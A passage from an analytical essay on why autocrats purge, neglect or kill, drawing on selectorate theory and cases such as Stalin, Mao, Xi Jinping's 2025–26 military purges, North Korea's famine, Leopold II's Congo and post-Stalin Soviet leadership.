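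A constitution can also name a successor. *Countering Coups* (Frantz and Stein 2017) finds that dictators with succession rules face fewer coup attempts, because ambitious members of the elite have more to gain by waiting than by plotting. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng 2021) finds that African autocracies that formally make the vice president the successor are more likely to have peaceful transitions. Meng argues that a vice president, unlike an heir without a power base, has the resources to deter other factions from challenging the succession.

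Sharman doubts that the succession rules themselves protect these rulers. Using 2,400 annual observations from 103 countries, he estimated the risk of a coup and found that autocracies were less likely to have a vice president when that risk was high. If mainly secure rulers appoint successors, researchers may credit the successors for security that already existed. Frantz and Stein tried to deal with this problem by using a statistical method called instrumental variables, but it works only if the variables that predict succession rules don't affect coups in some other way.

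Mexico's ruling party managed eleven peaceful handovers between 1934 and 2000 without naming an heir far in advance. Each president chose his successor from the cabinet near the end of a six-year term and kept several candidates hopeful until then. The losers therefore had little time to organise. The heir had little reason to rebel because he knew when the president would leave, which an heir cannot know when a dictator intends to rule until he dies.

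### Whether long-serving rulers have more to fear

Autocrats who survive their early years usually become safer. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2018 estimates imply that rulers with the smallest coalitions are about a third as likely to be removed by domestic opponents after ten years in office as after one. Most of that decline is in removals under the regime's own rules. The risk of a coup or revolution hardly falls in these estimates, unlike in their later work.

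Age has the opposite effect. In the same 2018 study, each extra ten years of age increased the risk of a coup or revolution by about 60%, so a ruler of 75 would face more than three times the risk of an otherwise similar ruler of 50. In the year a ruler died of a chronic illness, his overall risk of removal was nearly four times that of a healthy ruler. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest that supporters let the Shah of Iran and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines fall because both men were seriously ill. An old ruler may therefore have good reason to fear removal even after decades in power.

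A ruler who is known to be ill need not respond by purging. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith predict that a ruler will shrink his coalition when a coup is the main danger. They expect a ruler known to be ill to expand it instead, because he needs to win back support and can leave the cost of a larger coalition to his successor.

### Stalin's last years

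Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the Politburo, recalled that Stalin spoke in the late 1940s of being old and named two younger men who might replace him, Alexei Kuznetsov as leader of the party and Nikolai Voznesensky as head of the government. Both had made their careers in Leningrad. In 1949, in what became known as the Leningrad affair, the police arrested them and other officials linked to the city, on charges that grew out of an unauthorised trade fair and alleged attempts to build a separate power base. Stalin had abolished the death penalty in 1947 but restored it in January 1950, and that October a court sentenced Kuznetsov, Voznesensky and four others to death.

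The crown-prince problem fits this case well, if Mikoyan remembered correctly. Stalin would have made the two men more powerful by naming them, and given their rivals a reason to destroy them. Georgy Malenkov and Lavrenty Beria, who also hoped to lead the country, gained from the affair. Stalin may have believed the accusations, or he may have used them to remove a network he did not control.

The Doctors' Plot is harder to explain as a struggle over the succession. In January 1953 the newspaper *Pravda* accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of murdering Soviet leaders under cover of medical treatment. The police had already arrested Stalin's own physician, Vladimir Vinogradov, who had reportedly advised him to rest. The doctors had no troops and no claim to power, though Stalin, at 74, could plausibly have feared whoever treated him. He had attacked his old colleagues Molotov and Mikoyan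 in October 1952, and some historians think he was preparing a new purge of the leadership. He died on 5 March 1953, and the government cleared the doctors about a month later.

Stalin's regime issued far fewer death sentences for political crimes in his last years than during the Great Terror, when he was in his late fifties. Official records list about 3,900 between 1950 and 1953, less than 1% of the number in the Terror. But the labour camp population peaked around 1950, so other forms of repression remained severe. Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevnyuk argue in *Cold Peace* (2004) that his behaviour in these years followed a political logic, even when it seemed erratic. Voznesensky was the only full member of the Politburo he killed after the war.

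### Mao's successors

Mao Zedong turned on two chosen successors. One was Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, who had taken over much of the daily work of government after the famine of 1959–61. In 1962 Liu told a large party conference that the famine was mostly man-made. In May 1966, when Mao was 72, the party circular that launched the Cultural Revolution warned that men like Khrushchev were being trained as successors. Khrushchev had denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and Mao had reason to expect the same from Liu.

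Mao could have removed Liu without destroying him. In August 1966 he had Liu demoted from second to eighth place in the leadership, and Liu did not resist. Red Guards later beat and humiliated Liu, the party expelled him in 1968, and he died in detention the next year after poor medical care. If Mao was trying to protect how he would be remembered after his death, he would still have had a reason to persecute Liu even if his hold on office had been completely secure.

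In 1969 the party constitution named the defence minister, Lin Biao, as Mao's successor. Within about a year, Mao suspected that Lin's supporters were moving too fast, and he began to weaken the generals around Lin. In September 1971 Lin fled with his wife and son, and all three died when their plane crashed in Mongolia. The official account is that Lin had plotted to kill Mao. Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun argue in *The Tragedy of Lin Biao* (1996) that Lin was a reluctant heir who mostly tried to follow Mao's wishes. Lin's son does seem to have discussed a coup, but only after Mao had begun to move against the family. If this is right, Mao's suspicion was the main cause of the break and gave Lin's family its motive to plot.

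Liu was five years younger than Mao, and Lin was 14 years younger. Hua Guofeng, Mao's final choice, was 27 years younger and took over when Mao died in 1976. Tullock's argument would predict this order. The timing also fits Zhou's model, since Mao broke with Liu ten years before his own death and with Lin five years before it. But Hua also had the weakest following of the three, which may have reassured Mao more than his age did.

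### China's generals in 2025 and 2026

Xi Jinping, who is 73 and has led China since 2012, has not named a successor. In October 2025 the authorities expelled nine senior officers from the Communist Party, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. On 24 January 2026 they announced an investigation of the commission's other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and its chief of staff, Liu Zhenli. The state removed Zhang from the commission in August, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026).

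Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported on 21 September that the Politburo had approved the expulsion of both men from the party. The official statement accuses them of forming cliques, being disloyal to the party and taking huge bribes to help others win promotion. Military prosecutors will take up their cases. The Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command* reports that five of the seven members appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 have been removed, leaving Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin.

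Officially, this is an anti-corruption campaign that has strengthened the army. Corruption in the Chinese military is well documented, so the charges may be true. But if many generals took bribes, corruption does not explain why Xi moved against these ones. The Free Press Journal interprets the charge of building factions to mean that Zhang had created a network able to challenge the party's chain of command. Corruption can also build such a network, because an officer who buys a promotion from a general owes his career to that general rather than to Xi.

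The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) describes Zhang as a close ally of Xi. At 75, according to Mint's *China expels 2 top generals ‘disloyal’ to CCP*, he was older than Xi and an unlikely heir, but he could still have influenced the choice of heir or decided which side the army took in a struggle. Xi may also have purged Zhang because he was secure enough to do so, as the model of purge timing suggests. The public evidence doesn't establish Xi's motive or show that Zhang was planning a coup.

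### Why old rulers might purge more

An ageing ruler has fewer years left in which to reward his allies, so they have less to gain from staying loyal. If he expects their loyalty to fade once he is visibly ill, he has a reason to remove the strongest of them while he still looks healthy. This would explain attacks on powerful generals and heirs, but not attacks on doctors.

An ageing ruler may also have lost his honest advisers. Mao dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, in 1959 for criticising the policies that led to the famine, and other officials learned to keep quiet. This dictator's dilemma comes from a ruler's earlier repression rather than his age, so a young ruler who had silenced his critics would have the same problem. When Stalin collapsed in March 1953, his guards spent hours too afraid to disturb him, and some of the country's best doctors were in prison.

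Ageing could make a ruler more suspicious. Alexander Myasnikov, one of the doctors who treated Stalin as he was dying, later blamed much of Stalin's cruelty on hardened arteries in the brain, but that cannot easily explain the Great Terror fifteen years earlier. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that economic growth rose slightly as chronically ill leaders approached death, which is evidence against a general decline in their ability, though a ruler can manage an economy competently and still misjudge his colleagues.

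The pattern may also come from the cases people remember. Francisco Franco of Spain named Prince Juan Carlos as his heir in 1969 and kept him in place until his own death in 1975, but quiet successions like this attract less attention than the death of Lin Biao. Long reigns also give rulers more time for late purges. Military purges occurred in 10% of the years Sudduth studied. If the risk were the same every year, whatever the ruler's age, a ruler who stayed in power for 30 years would have a 65% chance of carrying out at least one purge in his last ten.

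Long rule can also give a ruler more personal control over appointments and the security forces. Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Joseph Wright and Xu Xu found in *Personalization of Power and Repression in Dictatorships* (2020) that repression increased as power became more concentrated in the ruler's hands. Repression also helps a ruler concentrate power, so the influence may run both ways. But their finding suggests that a ruler may become crueller late in his rule because fewer people are left who can refuse an order, regardless of his age or any growing danger.

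## Neglect and cruelty toward people who are neither useful nor threatening

A ruler could at least imagine fearing the Soviet Koreans, Stalin's generals and Mao's heirs. But every autocracy also has people with no troops, no organisation and no foreign allies, and some of them do no work that the ruler needs. If cruelty came only from the fear of losing power, these people should be safe.

How a ruler who cares only about survival will treat a group depends partly on whether he needs their work or support and whether they could endanger him.

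| | They could endanger him | They could not |
|---|---|---|
| He needs their work or support | Bargaining or co-optation | Coerced labour |
| He does not need them | Repression | Neglect |

An autocrat has no reason to spend anything on people who are neither useful nor threatening, even on hurting them. By contrast, if he crushes people he needs, he loses what they provide, and if they can also fight back, he does better to pay them or make concessions. People he needs but doesn't fear can't make him pay them, so he can force them to work for little more than their keep. If he fears people he doesn't need, he can jail, expel or kill them without losing anything he values.

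### Bargaining, forced labour and repression

In 1970, Polish soldiers killed more than 40 people during strikes and protests on the Baltic coast, and the communist party leader, Władysław Gomułka, lost his post within days. When strikes spread from the Gdańsk shipyard in August 1980, the government had to bargain. It signed an agreement allowing an independent trade union, Solidarity, which soon had almost ten million members. In December 1981, General Wojciech Jaruzelski ended the bargain by declaring martial law and interning thousands of activists. A ruler who bargains with useful people therefore has reason to look for a way to make them less dangerous.

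Equatorial Guinea fits the prediction about coerced labour, at least at first. Its cocoa plantations relied on Nigerian migrants until the mid-1970s, when Nigeria evacuated them because of abuse. President Francisco Macías Nguema, who had already killed or driven abroad much of the educated class, forced some 20,000 of his own citizens to take their place, but cocoa production still collapsed. A ruler has reason to keep his workers fit to work, but their usefulness gives them little protection if he thinks he can easily replace them, as Leopold II's agents in the Congo thought they could.

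The Marsh Arabs of southern Iraq lived by fishing, cutting reeds and keeping buffalo, and contributed little to a government funded by oil. After the uprising of 1991, rebels and deserters hid in their marshes. Saddam Hussein's forces shelled the villages, and his engineers built dams and canals that drained about 90% of the marshland by 2000. Perhaps 40,000 of some 250,000 inhabitants remained in 2003. Few of the inhabitants could have been rebels, but Saddam lost almost nothing by driving them out.

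### When a ruler can afford to neglect people

Neglected people have a grievance and may revolt, so neglect is not obviously safe. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, set out a formal model of this problem, which they tested further in 2010. The ruler's income is

R + N × r × f(g).

R stands for free resources, which are state income that does not depend on the population's work, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. The rest of the state's income comes from N people who pay a share r of their output, f(g), in tax. Output rises with the public goods they receive, g. The ruler spends pg on public goods, where p is their price, and Wz on private goods, or z for each of his W supporters. He keeps what is left.

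He has to meet two conditions. His supporters must prefer him to a challenger:

v(g) + u(z) + [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − W/S) × u(z) ≥ the challenger's best immediate offer.

Here v and u measure how much people value public and private goods, and δ is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. The third term is the loyalty advantage from selectorate theory, the future private goods that a defector expects to lose. The second condition is that ordinary people must not find it worthwhile to revolt:

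P(g) × [V − v(g)/(1 − δ)] ≤ k.

P(g) is the chance that a revolt succeeds, V is the value of life after a successful one, v(g)/(1 − δ) is the value of receiving today's public goods forever, and k is the cost of rebelling. More public goods leave people with less to gain from a revolution, but also make it easier to organise one, which raises P(g). Suppose k = 10 and these effects produce the following figures.

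| Public goods | Chance that a revolt succeeds | Gain if it succeeds | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| 5 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 | 9 |

People revolt only when public goods are at the middle level, 5. At 1 they are miserable but can't organise, and at 9 they can organise but are fairly content. To avoid a revolt, a ruler whose supporters would be satisfied with 5 must therefore cut public goods to 1 or raise them to 9.

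Whether a ruler cuts or expands public goods depends largely on where his money comes from. Cutting them lowers his tax income, but it also makes his supporters depend more on private goods, so they become more loyal and he can keep a larger share of the money. Suppose his tax income, after paying for public goods, is 20 if he cuts and 100 if he expands, and he can keep 60% of his total income if he cuts but 40% if he expands. Without free resources, meaning income that doesn't come from taxes, cutting leaves him 12 and expanding leaves him 40, so he expands. With free resources of 400, cutting leaves him 252 and expanding leaves him 200, so he cuts. In this example, he does better by cutting whenever free resources exceed 140.

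Free resources also give people more reason to revolt, because a more democratic government would share the money more widely. A ruler with oil may therefore have to suppress even more of the public goods that help people organise. In this model, he can protect himself by keeping people poor and isolated, without killing anyone.

### Oil, aid and leader survival

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that for leaders with small coalitions, extra non-tax revenue worth 10% of GDP cut the risk of losing office by about half. Extra oil exports of the same size cut it by about 20%. A large rise in protest over three years (one standard deviation) increased the risk by 20–30% in most of their tests. None of these factors made a clear difference to leaders with large coalitions. The evidence on specific resources is fragile, because neither oil nor aid was statistically significant when the analysis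 included both. It also relies on the measure of coalition size (W) that Clarke and Stone criticised.

Repression, measured by torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment, did not predict how long leaders stayed in power. This counts against the claim that rulers repress because it keeps them in power, although rulers at greater risk of losing power may repress more, which would hide any benefit.

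The results on political change fit the model better. The estimates imply that in countries with the smallest coalitions, rising protest led to a larger coalition if oil exports were below about 6% of GDP, and a smaller one if they were above it. Oil combined with rising protest still predicted a shrinking coalition when Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared each country only with itself. They also cite Nicolas van de Walle's work on Africa. In his account, Benin and Zambia democratised after international lenders withdrew support during a crisis, while French money helped the governments of Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire survive without reform.

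They report in a footnote that in countries with small coalitions, natural disasters increased protest, but the more people a disaster killed, the less protest followed. They do not explain why, but survivors of a deadly disaster may be too weak or scattered to organise. If so, a ruler who lets victims die may be in less danger than one who feeds them in crowded camps.

### Equatorial Guinea after oil

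Macías's nephew and successor, Teodoro Obiang, had ruled for about fifteen years when foreign companies found large offshore oilfields in the mid-1990s. The companies needed few local workers, and the government no longer needed cocoa. For a time the country had the highest income per head in sub-Saharan Africa. Yet about half of its people lacked safe water close to home, and its child vaccination rates were among the lowest in the world. In 2004 a US Senate investigation found that the government, its officials and their relatives controlled accounts worth up to $700 million at a single Washington bank.

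The government also suppressed the means of organising, as the model predicts. It allowed hardly any independent media. When residents of the island of Annobón complained in July 2024 about a construction company's use of explosives, the government arrested dozens of them and cut off the island's internet for at least a year.

With oil, Equatorial Guinea's rulers went from forcing their subjects to work and killing them to mostly ignoring them. Obiang still had opponents jailed and tortured, but nothing under him matched his uncle's terror. The change began well before the oil did, and some of it probably came from the difference between the two men.

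A ruler with oil wealth need not neglect people. The ruling families of Kuwait and Qatar have given their citizens free health care and public jobs, perhaps because each has few citizens to pay and wants their support against larger neighbours. The prediction of neglect is therefore weaker than the other three. The need to survive gives a ruler no reason to help people who are neither useful nor threatening, but a rich ruler could help them with little danger to himself.

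### Who ate in North Korea

*Famine in North Korea* (Haggard and Noland 2007) estimates that the famine of the 1990s killed between 600,000 and one million people, or 3–5% of the population. *The Politics of Famine in North Korea* (Natsios 1999), by a former American aid official, puts the toll at two to three million, and HRNK's *Is There a Famine in North Korea* (2025) still gives three million as the upper estimate. Even by Haggard and Noland's lower estimate, the famine killed about as many people as Stalin's police executed in the Great Terror, in a country with about a seventh of the Soviet Union's population.

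Most North Koreans depended on state rations. According to Human Rights Watch's *Past Problems of Famine and Hunger*, the system favoured senior party officials, soldiers and police over people the government considered disloyal. Factory workers in the north-eastern cities had also been useful to the state, because they produced steel, chemicals and fertiliser. Their work lost that value when their factories lost cheap fuel and materials from the Soviet Union and China.

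Natsios argues that in 1994 the North Korean government cut off food shipments to four eastern provinces that mattered less to its survival than the west did. From 1996, he writes, it gave food selectively to the capital, party officials and workers in critical industries. In a talk at the Wilson Center, he said the north-east received no deliveries for two and a half years, and that the government also cut off workers in "unessential industries" such as mining.

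Haggard and Noland are more cautious. The government may have had little grain to send, and the transport system had broken down. They think about four million people escaped extreme deprivation, but many of them, including soldiers, still went hungry. The government's handling of foreign aid is better evidence. It insisted on receiving food at a west-coast port and did not agree to direct shipments to the east until May 1997. Natsios calculated that eastern ports received only 18% of the World Food Programme's aid in 1997–98, although about a third of the population lived in the eastern provinces.

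The government also bought less food abroad as aid arrived, and spent the savings on other things. Transport breakdowns can't explain that decision.

North Korea's government treated people better when they had some power over it. In 1995 it cut farmers' annual grain ration from 167 kg to 107 kg a person, less than they needed to live. Farmers hid grain in response, and about half of the 1996 maize harvest went missing. The government raised the ration again in 1999, probably because it could not collect enough grain otherwise. City rations did not recover. A defector told Natsios that Kim Jong Il had also tried to close the private food markets but gave up after unrest in the cities.

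### Why accountability prevents famine

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. A famine usually threatens only a small part of a country's population, and a government can often prevent it at modest expense by giving the poor work or money. But rulers don't starve themselves, so a government may have little political reason to act unless newspapers can report the deaths and voters can punish it for them. A free press also informs the government. Haggard and Noland could not tell whether North Korea's leaders didn't know how bad conditions were in the east or knew and ignored it.

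Sen contrasted India, which has avoided famine on the colonial scale since independence, with China, where 30 million or more people died between 1958 and 1962. His claim is too strong if it means that democracies never let people starve. Haggard and Noland's list of twentieth-century famines includes 130,000 deaths in the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972–73, but that was about 0.3% of the state's population, less than a tenth of the share who died in North Korea's famine. Sen and Jean Drèze also acknowledged that democracy had done much less against chronic hunger. They calculated that India's ordinary death rate, which was higher than China's, caused about as many extra deaths every eight years as China's entire famine.

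### Famines caused by taking food

China's famine resulted mainly from requisition, in which the state takes food from the people who grow it, rather than from a neglectful failure to supply food. Officials reported inflated harvests to please their superiors. If a commune harvests 100 tonnes but reports 200, and the state takes 30% of the reported amount, the villagers are left with 40 tonnes instead of 70.

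In the Soviet famine of 1932–33, Stalin exported more than a million tonnes of grain each year and stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food. The peasants who died were among the most useful people in the country, so their position was closer to coerced labour than to neglect. Even a government that cared only about its own survival should have kept them alive. But Stalin evidently valued the grain above the people who grew it, and he also distrusted Ukrainian peasants politically. Historians still disagree about whether he meant to kill them.

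Haggard and Noland found no evidence that North Korea deliberately starved particular groups. But its government had banned private trade in grain and punished people who travelled without permission to find food. Some of those who died might have survived without these restrictions.

### Harmless people who are in the way

People with no power can still occupy land or consume resources that a ruler or his supporters want. The Aché, a small group of forest hunters, posed no danger to General Alfredo Stroessner's government in Paraguay. As ranchers and settlers moved into the forest in the 1960s and 1970s, they killed some of the Aché, and officials gathered others on a reservation where many died of disease.

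*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) predicts that mass killing is most likely where income from natural resources is large, labour is unproductive and institutions constrain how a government shares that income. Suppose a minority makes up 40% of a population of one million and receives 40% of the oil money. If the government kills or expels half of the minority, the remaining 200,000 people make up 25% of the population and can claim only 25% of the money. Losing the victims' labour matters little if it was unproductive. Esteban and colleagues report that data on countries and ethnic groups support the role of oil, gas and diamonds.

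Nazi Germany made a similar calculation about disabled people. Its doctors and officials gassed about 70,000 patients in 1940 and 1941, and a statistician worked out how much food and money the deaths had saved. But care in institutions was a small expense for the German state, and the officials had already decided that the patients' lives were worthless.

### The Holocaust and Cambodia

Nazi Germany and its allies murdered about six million Jews. In 1933 Jews made up less than 1% of Germany's population and had no army, territory or state behind them, yet Hitler claimed that they had caused Germany's defeat in 1918 and controlled both Soviet communism and Western finance. His fear may have been sincere, but it did not come from his position as ruler. Another ruler of Germany with the same foreign enemies would have had no reason to fear Jews comparable to Stalin's reason for fearing Soviet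 Poles. Stalin's fear was exaggerated, but there was a Polish state across the border.

The desire for Jewish property explains more of the persecution than of the killing. The historian Götz Aly argued in *Hitler's Beneficiaries* (2005) that stolen Jewish property helped pay for the war and keep ordinary Germans content. But a government can rob people without killing them, and many victims were poor families in eastern Europe who owned little. Christian Gerlach found that concern over food supplies sped up the killing in occupied Poland in 1942. That helps explain the timing, but not why the Germans chose to stop feeding Jews first.

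The Nazis' treatment of useful workers is the clearest evidence against a purely strategic explanation of cruelty. The German army let about two million Soviet prisoners die by early 1942, mostly from hunger, cold and disease. When Germany ran short of labour, it kept more of the remaining prisoners alive to work. Work also delayed the deaths of some Jews, as in the Łódź ghetto, but it did not change the policy of killing them. In September 1942 General Curt von Gienanth warned that removing Jewish workers would damage war production in occupied Poland, and he soon lost his command. In November 1943 the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jews around Lublin in two days, many of them forced labourers.

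Ideology can explain why Hitler wanted these people dead. The structural argument cannot, though it can explain why nobody inside Germany was able to stop him.

Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge is a more mixed case. About 1.7 million people, more than a fifth of the population, died between 1975 and 1979 from execution, starvation, overwork and disease. The new government feared both Vietnam and its own members, and many of the prisoners in its main torture centre, S-21, were Khmer Rouge cadres. Its officers also killed prisoners' children, partly so that the children could not take revenge as adults.

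But the Khmer Rouge also killed teachers, doctors and other educated people whose skills it badly needed. Cadres told people driven out of the cities, "To keep you is no gain, to lose you is no loss," even though the government's plans for huge rice harvests depended on their labour. The government expelled most of the Vietnamese minority in 1975, then killed almost all of the roughly 20,000 who remained, when it could have expelled them too. Fear of Vietnam may explain why it chose them, but such a small, unarmed minority could hardly have helped an invader much. The Khmer Rouge's purges of its own ranks did help Vietnam, because officers who had fled there to escape them returned with the army that overthrew Pol Pot in January 1979.

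## Does the ruler's character matter after all?

Hitler's hatred of Jews did not come from his office, so his case alone refutes the claim that position explains all cruelty by rulers. But it is weak evidence of how much character matters in more ordinary dictatorships. Testing that would require putting the same person in different positions and different people in the same position. A few historical cases come close to such a test.

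### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a territory more than 70 times the size of Belgium. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, treats Leopold's rule of both countries as a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the ruler's personality and upbringing were the same in each.

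In Belgium, Leopold had to work with ministers who needed the support of an elected parliament. He resented this, but Bueno de Mesquita credits him with backing reforms. Workers gained the right to strike in 1873, a large public works programme followed in 1886, and a law of 1889 banned employing children under twelve. In the Congo, which he never visited, his agents forced villagers to collect rubber. His police, the Force Publique, received low wages plus commissions on what they delivered. They also earned rewards for killing rebels and had to present severed right hands as proof, so they cut off the hands of people who had not rebelled, including children. As many as ten million people may have died. That figure is an estimate of the fall in population, which includes deaths from disease and a drop in births, and nobody had counted the population beforehand.

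Selectorate theory attributes the contrast to the difference in size between the two coalitions. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) identifies Leopold's winning coalition in the Congo as the Force Publique, a small group he could pay from the proceeds of rubber.

Leopold's character can't explain this difference by itself, but other things differed too. He ruled the Congolese from thousands of kilometres away, he and his agents regarded them as an inferior race, and Belgium had no wild rubber. Bueno de Mesquita answers the point about race by citing Mobutu, who ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997 with a small coalition. By the estimates he cites, Mobutu killed hundreds of thousands of people, and torture was more common under him than in the average African country. So a government there could be brutal without racism. But Leopold's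 victims numbered in the millions even though he ruled for nine years less, so racism may still have made the killing much worse.

The rubber trade raises a harder objection. Bueno de Mesquita argues that other colonial powers committed fewer atrocities than Leopold did because governments at home restrained them. But Adam Hochschild reports in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) that the rubber forests of the neighbouring French colony lost about half their people, roughly the same share as in Leopold's Congo, even though France was a republic. Selectorate theory can accommodate this, since Africans had no say in choosing either ruler, but then Leopold's personal ownership of the Congo did not make the difference.

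A better comparison is the Congo before and after 1908, when the Belgian state took it over. The rulers' distance and race stayed the same, and Bueno de Mesquita judges that conditions improved significantly. But the price of wild rubber also collapsed within a few years, which removed much of the reason for forced labour.

Leopold's coalitions are also less clear than the theory requires. The Belgian parliament and foreign opinion forced him to give up the Congo, so he evidently depended on more people than the Force Publique. In Belgium, most workers could not vote until 1893, so the law of 1889 protected people outside his coalition. It came three years after soldiers shot workers during riots and strikes, and fear of unrest may explain it better than the size of the electorate does.

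Fear explains very little of what Leopold did in the Congo. The villagers could not remove him, and he mistreated them because it was profitable. His case is good evidence that a ruler whom nobody can check may do things he would never do at home, but not that insecurity makes rulers cruel. Nor does it show what another owner would have done. Bueno de Mesquita argues from character when he concludes that the real Leopold was the ruler of the Congo rather than the king of Belgium, because in the Congo he was free to act as he liked. Leopold's position gave him money and freedom, and his greed determined how he used them. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that a few autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Deng Xiaoping in China, used the money left over after paying their supporters to benefit the public.

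### Stalin's associates without Stalin

The men who took over when Stalin died in March 1953 had helped him run the terror. Lavrenty Beria had run the secret police after Yezhov. *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian, 2022) reports that at a party meeting in 1957, Marshal Georgy Zhukov accused Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, another old Stalinist, of approving the execution of 38,679 people.

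Beria was nevertheless the first to dismantle the system. Within about a week he closed the political cases under way, including the Doctors' Plot. On 26 March he proposed to free about a million prisoners and halve the sentences of the rest, and the newspapers published the decree the next day. Tikhonov's *The End of the Gulag* describes how about 1.5 million people left the Gulag's camps and prisons over three months. That was roughly 60% of all prisoners. Gregory gives a lower figure of more than a million.

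Nobody could have planned the 1953 amnesty in the three weeks after Stalin's death, and Tikhonov found that officials had drafted similar schemes while he was alive. These officials were worried about the cost of the camps, not about the prisoners. In 1949 V. V. Chernyshev, who had asked in 1937 to deport the last Koreans from the Far East, proposed letting some prisoners in one northern region live as exiles with their families after five years in a camp. In 1951 Beria's associate S. S. Mamulov proposed turning 1.8 million prisoners into exiles, which would have saved the state 8 billion rubles a year. People convicted of stealing personal or public property made up 59% of Mamulov's list and 57% of those the amnesty freed two years later.

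The recorded objections to Mamulov's plan came from the head of the Gulag, who feared for production, and Tikhonov's account contains no record of Stalin's own view, so we can't conclude that only Stalin stood in the way. *Amnesty 1945* (Alexopoulos 2004) describes how Stalin himself freed over half a million prisoners after the war, his largest single release. Russian governments had also traditionally granted amnesties when a tsar died, according to *Release of Prisoners from the GULAG* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History). That custom might have led to some amnesty in 1953, though hardly one nearly three times the size of Stalin's largest.

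Stalin's successors chose to free the people they had least reason to fear. The decree covered people with sentences of up to five years, pregnant women, mothers of young children, the old, the young and the incurably ill. More than a million others stayed in the camps, including political prisoners and nationalists, and many of them revolted.

Stalin's successors did not spare each other at first. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Succession to Stalin* recounts how Beria's colleagues, alarmed by his rise and his control of the police, had soldiers arrest him on 26 June 1953. A secret court condemned him, and he was executed in December. Tikhonov calls him the last major political figure in Soviet history to be executed, although courts had several lesser police chiefs executed over the next three years. Molotov, Kaganovich and Malenkov tried and failed to remove Khrushchev in 1957.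 Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, Kaganovich went to manage a potash works, and Malenkov went to manage a power station. Khrushchev was ousted in 1964 and received a pension, and all four men died of natural causes.

### How colleagues can make each other safe

Only one member of a ruling group can be its leader, so most members should expect to lose a struggle at some point. A rule that losers retire unharmed works as insurance for all of them. But the winner would be a little safer if he broke it. Egorov and Sonin's work on killing rivals suggests that fear of the same treatment from his own successor might stop him.

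In a simplified version, staying in power is worth 100 to a ruler, a safe retirement is worth 40, and death is worth 0. If he kills a rival and later loses power, his successor will kill him. If he spares the rival and later loses power, his successor will let him retire, except in the last row of the table, where successors kill every ousted ruler.

| Situation | Risk of losing power if he kills | Risk if he spares | Value of killing | Value of sparing |
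|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader among equals, ordinary rival | 30% | 40% | 70 | 76 |
| Leader among equals, rival controls the police | 30% | 60% | 70 | 64 |
| Dominant ruler, ordinary rival | 2% | 12% | 98 | 92.8 |
| Leader among equals, successors show no mercy | 30% | 40% | 70 | 60 |

The first two rows resemble what happened to Molotov and Beria. The third offers a structural reason why Stalin killed his colleagues when he was strong and not when he was weak. A ruler who hardly expects to fall has little use for a successor's mercy, so he loses little by killing. The numbers are invented, and different numbers would give different results, but the explanation doesn't depend on any of these men having become kinder.

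The same logic helps explain why mass terror ended for people outside the leadership. A police force that could arrest anyone threatened every leader except the one who controlled it, so the others had a shared interest in weakening it. That shared interest did not protect ordinary people who rebelled. Soldiers used tanks against prisoners at the Kengir camp in 1954, and killed more than 20 striking workers and their supporters in Novocherkassk in 1962.

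Torigian is sceptical of theories in which leaders trade promises. He describes Soviet and Chinese politics after Stalin and Mao as a settling of scores, in which prestige, compromising information and control of the armed forces mattered more than bargains, and he argues that neither Khrushchev nor Deng wanted to share power. But one of his own examples suggests that leaders had another reason for restraint, because a new killing became a liability once they could use past killings against each other. In 1957 Zhukov attacked Molotov and Kaganovich with their record of executions, and the audience shouted "Butchers!"

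March 1953 also removed Stalin himself, and a critic can say that this was the change that mattered. Khrushchev was clearly dominant by 1958, and he still killed no rivals. A defender of the structural view can reply that he was never dominant as Stalin had been, since his colleagues removed him six years later. China offers some support for that reply. After Mao's death, Deng pushed aside Hua Guofeng, who kept a seat on the party's Central Committee until 2002, and a court gave Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, a suspended death sentence that it later commuted. Two ruling parties stopped killing their defeated leaders soon after a dominant ruler died, which would be a surprising coincidence if the new leader's temperament were the only cause.

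### Insecure rulers who killed few people

Ahmed Sékou Touré of Guinea and Mathieu Kérékou of Benin both ruled small, poor former French colonies in West Africa. Both called themselves socialists, personally dominated one-party states, and had good reason to fear for their power. In November 1970 Portuguese soldiers and Guinean exiles landed in Guinea's capital, Conakry, and tried to overthrow Touré but failed. In January 1977 the French mercenary Bob Denard flew into Cotonou, Benin's largest city, with about 90 men in a failed attempt to overthrow Kérékou.

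Touré responded with mass arrests and had four former officials hanged from a bridge in the capital. Many prisoners died in Camp Boiro, some after guards withheld food and water. Estimates of the number who died under his rule range from several thousand to 50,000. In Benin, Kérékou's police jailed and tortured opponents, and his guards shot his interior minister in 1975, but far fewer people were killed than in Guinea. In 1990, with the state bankrupt, he accepted a national conference that stripped him of most of his powers. He lost an election the next year and received immunity from prosecution.

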